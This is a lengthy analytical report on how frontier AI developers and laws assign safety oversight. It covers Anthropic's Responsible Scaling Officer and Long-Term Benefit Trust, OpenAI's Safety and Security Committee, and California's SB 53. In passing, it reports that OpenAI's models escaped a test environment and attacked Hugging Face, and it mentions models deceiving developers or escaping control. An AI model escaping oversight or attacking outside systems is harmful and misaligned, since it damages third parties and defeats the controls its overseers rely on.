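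On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the conclusion.

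Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a forecast, because by the time a speed-up shows in the data, much of the research has already happened. But the determination had less effect than it would have had a year earlier. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level. Now it has to carry out its own plans, which include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It must also publish its progress, subject to external review. These measures are useful, but none gives the RSO a clear point at which to say no.

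Three weeks later, as Eadicicco reported, Anthropic paused general releases anyway. The policy didn't require this, although since April it has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The pause is good evidence against the view that Anthropic would never stop without a binding promise. It shows little about the RSO, because an executive who had argued against pausing would not have broken any obvious rule.

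### OpenAI's preparedness post

At OpenAI, the head of preparedness has run the testing of models for catastrophic abilities and the design of safeguards, which make up much of the work that the Safety Advisory Group relies on. Neither the head of preparedness nor the group has a veto.

OpenAI's head of preparedness role has changed hands several times. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, led the preparedness team from its creation in October 2023 until OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head, moved to recruiting in 2025. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity, and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. About five months later, Scandinaro moved to a narrower job on the implications of AI that improves itself.

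TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. The reported change came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

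The two accounts mostly describe the same arrangement but differ on whether to call it a team. The arrangement is reasonable, because specialists who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner, and a central safety team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. The danger is that each specialist knows about one risk and nobody is responsible for all of them. OpenAI seems to be saying that Jain is. If so, its denial was useful, because TNW notes that the company had not previously named the executive to whom this work reports. But outsiders also need to know what Jain is required to do, and OpenAI has not published a duty for Jain comparable to the RSO's duty to approve deployments.

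OpenAI disbanded two earlier safety teams, one working on the control of superhuman AI and the other on the world's readiness for advanced AI. Together, these reorganisations make it hard to hold anyone to a long-term duty, even though each may have had a good reason. The person who promised a safeguard may have a different job by the time the company needs it.

Staff also need to feel safe raising objections. In October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the dismissed researchers said their firing would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended the dismissals, alleging a breach of trust. Even if OpenAI was right about the researchers, the remaining staff may have become afraid to speak up.

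### Two frameworks, two definitions of disaster

OpenAI's two frameworks overlap. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

If a model helped someone release a toxin that killed 200 people, the incident would be a catastrophe under the governance framework but would fall well short of severe harm under the older *Preparedness Framework*. A safety executive who followed only the *Preparedness Framework* might therefore miss a risk that the law covers.

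Anthropic's rules are similarly divided, and the six duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer fall under the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two sets of rules should specify whether the same person is responsible for both, but the policy leaves this unclear.

### Other developers

According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies had followed Anthropic in publishing such a framework by early 2026. The table compares the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI with those in the frameworks that five other developers published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

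| Company | Named person or office | Power to stop a release | Reporting line | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | RSO and CEO must both approve Risk Reports; RSO approves relevant deployments | Not stated; board and trust receive approved reports | No rule |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group; head of safety | CEO or designate; board can reverse | Group advises the CEO or designate | Group members serve one-year terms |
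| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | A governance body must accept the safety case before general release | Varies with the council | No rule |
| Meta | No individual; a leadership team | Leadership can refuse approval or require more safeguards | Not stated | No rule |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance; a Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework | These executives, or their delegates, make the final decision | Not stated | No rule |
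| Amazon | Senior leadership | Senior leadership makes the go/no-go decision | Testers report dangerous results to the head of model development, the chief security officer and lawyers | No rule |
| xAI | Planned "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control | No stated veto for risk owners | Not stated | No rule |

Google DeepMind's council has real power over a release because the model can't be released until the council accepts a safety case. But a council is harder to hold responsible than one person, since each member can say that the others were satisfied. xAI's plan makes one risk owner responsible for each danger but doesn't give that person a way to stop the model. Amazon usefully specifies who must hear about a bad test result, which makes it difficult for those people to claim later that nobody told them.

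None of these companies' frameworks protects the relevant people from dismissal. This may be the easiest gap to close. A company could require its board to hear from the safety executive before deciding whether to approve their removal. This would restrict the company very little unless it wanted to dismiss someone for objecting.

### What outsiders recommend and how they grade

Experts had broadly agreed on stronger arrangements before most of these frameworks existed. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports the results of a survey that Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent in early 2023 to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do. For example, 98% at least somewhat agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and let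 third parties audit their models.

The list included a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The RSO resembles the chief risk officer but lacks the audit team's independence. The survey is limited because the researchers chose whom to ask and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement. Someone who likes the idea of a chief risk officer might change their mind on hearing that the officer could delay a product by six months. The survey also took place before any company had tried to run such a system.

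Later assessments have graded what companies published. For the December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked eight experts to grade eight companies. They used 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta each got a D.

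SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, a large improvement but still far short of the standards in those other industries.

Both sets of grades are out of date, since they came before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI rearranged its safety staff. They also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a developer can earn points for describing a committee that never meets and may get no credit for a firm, effective safety chief it doesn't write about. The graders would probably most like to know how often a safety executive has refused to approve something, and what happened afterwards.

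People inside Anthropic are in the best position to find out whether its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has ever refused to approve a deployment. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's, and he wants legislation to require them. These evaluators could check the RSO's record if their access extends to deployment decisions.

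## Board safety committees and trusts

A safety executive whom the CEO can dismiss is only as independent as the CEO allows, so it matters who can overrule the CEO. At most listed companies, that is a board elected by the shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic both decided that shareholders should not have final authority over safety. At OpenAI, a nonprofit's board has that authority and acts on safety matters through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). At Anthropic, a group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects most of the directors.

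Anthropic's trustees have never had an open fight with the company's management. OpenAI's board had one in 2023, and lost.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control and investors got no votes. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity.

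On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the CEO. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Within three days Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal. Five days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats.

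The board seems to have had the legal right to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. In a 2024 interview, however, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

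Whoever is right about Altman, the directors could do little with their legal power once the staff and the main investor had sided with him. The staff also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, might well have collapsed. A board that suspects one model is unsafe needs a way to stop that model without dismissing the CEO and putting the whole company at risk.

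### A safety committee with the CEO on it

In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). On May 28, the board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board; directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman; and Altman.

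Fortune wrote that Altman's place on the committee could attract scrutiny. It deserved some, because the CEO would be helping to judge the safety of products he had decided to launch, and the committee would advise a board on which he also sat. He was still a member that August, when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

When OpenAI reorganized the committee in September 2024, Kolter became chair and Altman and Taylor left. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. The board defined the committee's powers in a resolution dated September 15. OpenAI has not published that resolution, even though its later promises to two state governments rely on it.

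### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would have kept some shares and a charitable programme but lost control of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's had a say in the plan because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's because it operates there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity.

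OpenAI dropped the plan under pressure from both attorneys general. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for concessions. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, counts 20 of them.

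In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the directors of its public benefit corporation may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Directors of such corporations usually balance purpose and profit.

Suppose that fixing the faulty hacking filter from the earlier hypothetical would cost a month of sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC can weigh those sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must disregard them. They can still argue that a month of sales would fund a lot of safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, since both arguments are about the mission. A director who wants to launch can usually find such an argument. The rule is still useful because if the minutes show directors discussing lost revenue, an attorney general has evidence of a breach.

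The SSC can require extra safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally stop it. A bad launch therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the model passed its tests. OpenAI also promised the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company.

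Approving a release and halting one are different powers, and the difference would matter if the committee were slow or badly informed. A launch that needs approval has to wait for the committee, while one that the committee can only halt goes ahead unless the committee learns of a problem and acts in time. The contract presumably specifies which launches need approval, but it isn't public, and OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

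The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. The chair can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the safety information that the company's directors receive. This would have answered only part of Toner's complaint, because the chair still wouldn't learn what management had kept from the directors.

The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, research access and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

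### Who can enforce the promises

OpenAI's memorandum with the California attorney general is much firmer than a company policy, because OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in who controls the company, a new mission, or the loss of its sole right to appoint the company's directors. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Notice gives the state time to go to court, but no power to veto the change.

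The memorandum is an agreement between the state and OpenAI only, so a hospital that lost a week of operations to a hacker using OpenAI's model would probably have to persuade an attorney general to act on it. However, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, California's attorney general is investigating the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

Not For Private Gain found two weak points in the structure. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but other shareholders can help remove them. A removal takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, and the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the time of the deal, the nonprofit owned about 26% of the company. If votes follow ownership and the nonprofit opposes a removal, the other shareholders need about nine-tenths of their 74%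 to reach two-thirds of the total. That would be difficult, but a few large investors could manage it if a delayed product made them angry enough.

Not For Private Gain also warns that the nonprofit's financial interest in the company could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold in value within 15 years. It would spend the proceeds on charity, but it would still have a reason to avoid delays because it benefits when the company grows quickly.

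### Two formal delays

Until May 2026, outsiders had no good evidence that the SSC had ever used its powers. Then Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" that the company delay a model. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information or data before its final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback.

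This is the best public evidence that a safety body at a frontier developer can slow a launch before anything has gone wrong. There is no comparable public example for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The routine requests for more data may matter more than the two formal requests, because they suggest that the company does wait for the committee's review, as it must if the approval right works.

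But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, why, or for how long. A company can accept a week's delay to finish some tests much more easily than an order to hold back a flagship model for three months, so "no pushback" could mean that the company respects its committee or that the committee hasn't asked for anything difficult. Kolter was also describing Kolter's own committee. Still, this was sworn testimony at a trial where the other side had every reason to challenge it.

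### The September 2026 assessment

Not For Private Gain published its review of the agreements in September 2026, ten months after the restructuring. The writers are lawyers and advocates from two groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They still regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, but their scoring was fairly restrained. Of the 20 commitments they checked, they rated five compliant and three potentially noncompliant. They rated eight more "presumed compliant", which mostly means that outsiders can't check them but nothing public suggests a breach. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

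One of the coalition's main concerns is staffing. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to support it. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

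The committee might have staff whom OpenAI has never mentioned, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove much by itself. Taylor's description is more worrying, because the attorneys general sought the agreements so that the company would not be the only judge of its own safety. If the committee does lack staff, the nonprofit's board is partly to blame, because it has the final say on which resources it reasonably needs and could ask for engineers at any time.

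A committee without staff depends on what management tells it. It can ask for another test, but it needs someone to notice that the first was badly designed. The coalition could not tell whether the committee knew about the earlier security failures that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The coalition's other main concern is that the boards overlap. When the coalition wrote, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These directors had to pursue only the mission when acting for the nonprofit, but when acting for the company they had to balance it against shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. OpenAI must train them every year on keeping the two roles separate. The company's own chief compliance officer runs this training with outside lawyers, which is slightly odd because the training covers directors' duties to the nonprofit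 as well as to the company.

The company must also have a majority of independent directors, but its board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily meets the requirement if only employees are excluded, but it may not under a broader definition. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo, one of the SSC's original members, owned a stake in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Many of the people who could slow OpenAI down would therefore lose money or business if it slowed, though this doesn't prove that any director made a bad decision.

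The coalition also noticed that OpenAI had not updated its *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025, so the document still left out the SSC's power to require safeguards or stop a model. Staff who consulted it about stopping a dangerous launch would not learn of the SSC's strongest power.

### A second independent voice

Under the agreements, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, but agreed to stay out of its model evaluations and any of its work that concerns OpenAI,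 so the government loses some of his expertise.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment a last-minute bare minimum. "Last-minute" is a bit harsh, since the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, but "bare minimum" is fair because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Two people with undivided loyalties have more influence on the committee, which is much smaller.

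In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new director, warns of a meaningful risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, and doubts that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If OpenAI had only wanted a quiet committee, it would probably have picked someone else. Christiano asks the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and adds that joining the board is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

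OpenAI's first annual report on progress towards its mission was due at about the same time. OpenAI had not published it by September, and it is unclear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain had asked that the report cover how often the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had, and whether the SSC's rights would survive if OpenAI went public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. The agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could meet that requirement without covering any of these topics.

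OpenAI maintains that the structure works as intended because the nonprofit controls the company and both have the same mission. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation credited the two attorneys general with strengthening the structure and argued that governance is better with people who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. The point about governance is true, but OpenAI's case would be much more convincing if the company published the resolution and the contract that define what those people can do.

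### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic wanted a similar separation between safety and profit. Unlike OpenAI, which began as a charity and later added a business, Anthropic was a business from the start, and it gave some of its shareholders' power to people who don't own it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which have no economic value and exist to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust also gained the right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company.

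In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust now has general authority to elect and remove most of the directors. According to Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026), the final prospectus puts that at four of seven.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees. Under the 2023 design, they serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic describes them as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It designed the trust to keep them free of any financial interest in the company, which makes them less conflicted than OpenAI's directors, several of whom do business with OpenAI.

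But the trustees have much weaker powers. They can't halt a release, and they vote on a Risk Report only if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in it. Their main power is to choose and replace directors, which takes time. If the trust learned that Anthropic was going to launch a dangerous model in three days, it would have to either persuade its four directors to step in or replace them before the launch.

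Once elected, those directors don't take orders from the trust. Like directors of any public benefit corporation, they must weigh the company's public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An Anthropic director voting on a safety question can therefore consider a month of lost sales, which an OpenAI director can't do.

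Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, closely read the October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That description fits the trust's early choices, which included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. People with that background should be good at spotting a CEO who is misleading the board, but they are less likely to notice that a test has missed a model's dangerous ability. Kolter and Christiano, by contrast, have spent much of their careers on such problems.

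### One share with 50.1% of the vote

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in November 2026. Buyers paid $83 a share for 1.127 billion shares, or about $94 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). On most questions, these buyers together cannot outvote a single share held by the founders.

The company has five classes of common stock:

- Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
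- Class N has the same economic rights but generally no vote. Most of its holders are business partners, including Amazon and Google.
- Class T belongs to the trust and elects the majority of the board.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. It belongs to a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders.
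- Class E goes to employees other than the founders and carries a vote on a few limited matters.

The founders' 50.1% doesn't depend on how much stock they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing any of this control. The control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, which might happen in five years or in thirty. Vonk explains that the extra votes then pass to the ordinary shareholders.

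The founders therefore fill three of the seven board seats. Among them, Dario Amodei is the CEO, and Daniela Amodei is the president and chairs the board. Because one holder has more than half of the general vote, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from its requirement that most directors be independent, although the trust's four seats may well give the board an independent majority anyway.

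### If the founders and the trust disagreed

The trust can outvote the founders on the board, but the founders have more shareholder votes than all the other shareholders combined. To see who would win a serious dispute, suppose the founders want to release a model that the trust's four directors think is too dangerous.

The board votes four to three against the release. Neither the founders nor ordinary shareholders can remove the four directors, because normally only the trust can. If the CEO ignores the vote, the board can appoint another. Up to this point the trust has the advantage, and it is in much the same position as OpenAI's board on the morning of November 17, 2023.

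The founders' recourse against the trust is to change it. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power has no end date but that the company can amend it. In Mowshowitz's interpretation, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' Class E shares carry a vote on only a few matters, presumably including changes to the trust.

Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent. Investors such as Amazon and Google were an obvious concern. Anthropic has now moved this power towards its founders and staff, which makes a takeover by impatient investors much less likely.

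Employees would probably decide a fight between Anthropic's founders and its trust. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff overruled the board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has in effect given its staff a formal way to do the same. A formal process is more orderly than a mass resignation, and employees often know more about a model's dangers than trustees who read reports about it. But employees are also the group most likely to side with the founders against the trust, because many own shares that could lose value if the company held back its best product, and most would find it hard to vote against founders they work for and admire.

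Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, once enough founders have left. Until then, the trust is better seen as a check that works as long as the founders accept it or the employees refuse to help remove it.

### Keeping shareholders out

The case for this structure is that many investors in a fast-growing company will object to a delay, especially if a competitor is about to launch something better. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. Vonk reports that the founders, in their letter in the prospectus, reserve the right to move more slowly for safety, even if the company loses ground to its competitors.

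Anthropic exercised something like that right on November 30, when it announced the pause in general releases of new frontier models. Its shares had begun trading 11 days earlier, on November 19. At an ordinary company, investors would demand an explanation from a CEO who held back the main product so soon after going public, and they might demand a new CEO. Anthropic's investors could complain or sell, but they couldn't vote anyone out. The pause is good evidence that the structure gives the founders room to be careful. It is also some evidence against Mowshowitz's October prediction that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

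Investors can still apply pressure without a vote, though, for example as suppliers of chips and loans. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, and Anthropic can still ask it for another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions.

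The argument against this arrangement is that it also protects the founders from shareholder pressure when they are reckless themselves. Shareholders mostly want money, but they also dislike catastrophes, lawsuits and executives who hide problems. In an ordinary company, they can replace a board that ignores all three. Vonk points out that seven founders and five trustees now decide what happens to a system that millions of people rely on, and that governments provide most of the remaining oversight.

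If the founders and the trust agreed to launch an unsafe model, nobody else at Anthropic would have the votes to stop them. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the ones with OpenAI. The original trust agreement allowed the company and some large, long-standing shareholders to enforce its terms, but neither represents third parties that a misused model might harm, such as a hospital whose network it brings down.

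The founders may be more careful than the average investor, as their record since the share sale suggests. But the structure protects whatever they decide, and would have protected a decision to launch just as well. Anthropic could keep nearly all of its protection from shareholders and still accept an outside check, for example by promising an attorney general that its directors will ignore profit on safety questions. OpenAI could keep the attorneys general's oversight and fill more of the nonprofit's board with people who have no stake in the company's sales.

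### The committee and the trust compared

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | The nonprofit's board | The trustees choose their successors |
| Who can remove or overrule them | The nonprofit's board; it must tell California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority | Founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust |
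| Power to halt a release | Yes, even if the model is below the risk thresholds | No; it votes on Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, and can replace most of the directors |
| Information rights | Chair observes the company's board meetings and receives all safety information that its directors get | Approved Risk Reports; advance notice of some major board actions; can request an external review |
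| Own staff | None publicly known; the company must supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs | Not disclosed |
| Outside enforcer | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | No agreement with an attorney general; the 2023 terms let the company and some shareholders enforce the trust |

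## What statutes require of companies and of individuals

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that give public officials some grounds for objecting if a company's executives, directors and trustees all agree to launch an unsafe model. The laws mostly require a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The fines fall on the company, and none of the four laws fines an executive for a bad decision about a model. Lawmakers did consider duties for individuals, and California's first attempt went furthest in proposing them.

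### The duties that California dropped

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down completely. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

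Two provisions concerned individuals. A developer had to designate senior staff responsible for making employees and contractors follow the safety protocol. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. An early draft made signing a false statement perjury, but Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones in August 2024.

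An officer who has to sign for the company's compliance has a good reason to ask awkward questions first. The signature requirement would also have meant that one identifiable person had accepted a duty in advance, and Thompson's argument for overseers depends on that step.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. Staff of a California State Assembly committee called its approach "very light-touch", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The version Newsom signed omits the shutdown requirement, the annual audit and the officer's signature.

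### What SB 53 requires before a launch

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 basic computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but they aren't subject to the law's civil penalties.

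AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. These include how the company sets risk thresholds, reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and manages the risks of internal use. The framework must also cover the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company does all this. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to mandating a named safety executive. A company could probably satisfy it by describing a committee, and the law sets no minimum for the committee's powers.

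With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

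The definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also requires the harm to come from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. In the hypothetical case of the gang that broke into a hospital's network, the attack would fall outside the definition if the gang's members directed it themselves, however much damage they did. It could count only if they let the model carry out the attack without meaningful human supervision.

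California's AI safety law gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. An incident counts only if it kills or injures someone, is a billion-dollar disaster, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models didn't trigger the law's disclosure rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener considers the gap a mistake.

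OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, so there was little time to act on it.

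SB 53's enforcement provisions are weak. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect companies. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. One launch could involve several violations, but $1 million is a tenth of the fine in the earlier hypothetical example, and that fine was already far too small to deter an early release.

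### Protection for the person who objects

SB 53 gives safety executives some protection from dismissal, which none of the developers' frameworks provides. It protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Anthropic's RSO and OpenAI's head of safety would almost certainly qualify.

Under SB 53, a safety executive whom the CEO dismisses for refusing to approve a launch has no claim based on the refusal alone. But the statute protects a warning to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior to the executive if the executive reasonably believes that it reveals a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A written warning to the CEO could therefore help the executive considerably in a later case. If the executive shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company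 has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay the executive's legal fees.

The whistleblower protection has large gaps. It covers employees, which seems to leave out contractors, and it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. A danger that might kill 20 people is too small to qualify unless the company has also broken the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is protected. An engineer who notices a problem outside their own job has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

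Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. This is the only part of SB 53 that directly involves the board. It doesn't specify what directors must do about the reports, but it makes it much harder for them to claim later that they didn't know about the concerns raised.

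### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than bad publicity. SB 53 now makes it illegal for a company to violate its own safety framework, though the company still writes the framework and the law sets no safety standards.

If the company in the earlier hypothetical had put its 1% limit for missed hacking requests in the framework SB 53 requires, it would have violated the law on the day it launched with a filter that missed 5% of them. The attorney general wouldn't have to wait for an attack or prove who caused it.

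But a rival whose framework promises only "appropriate filters" could probably launch the same model with the same filter without violating anything. The law therefore makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, so a lawyer choosing between the two wordings will choose the vague one.

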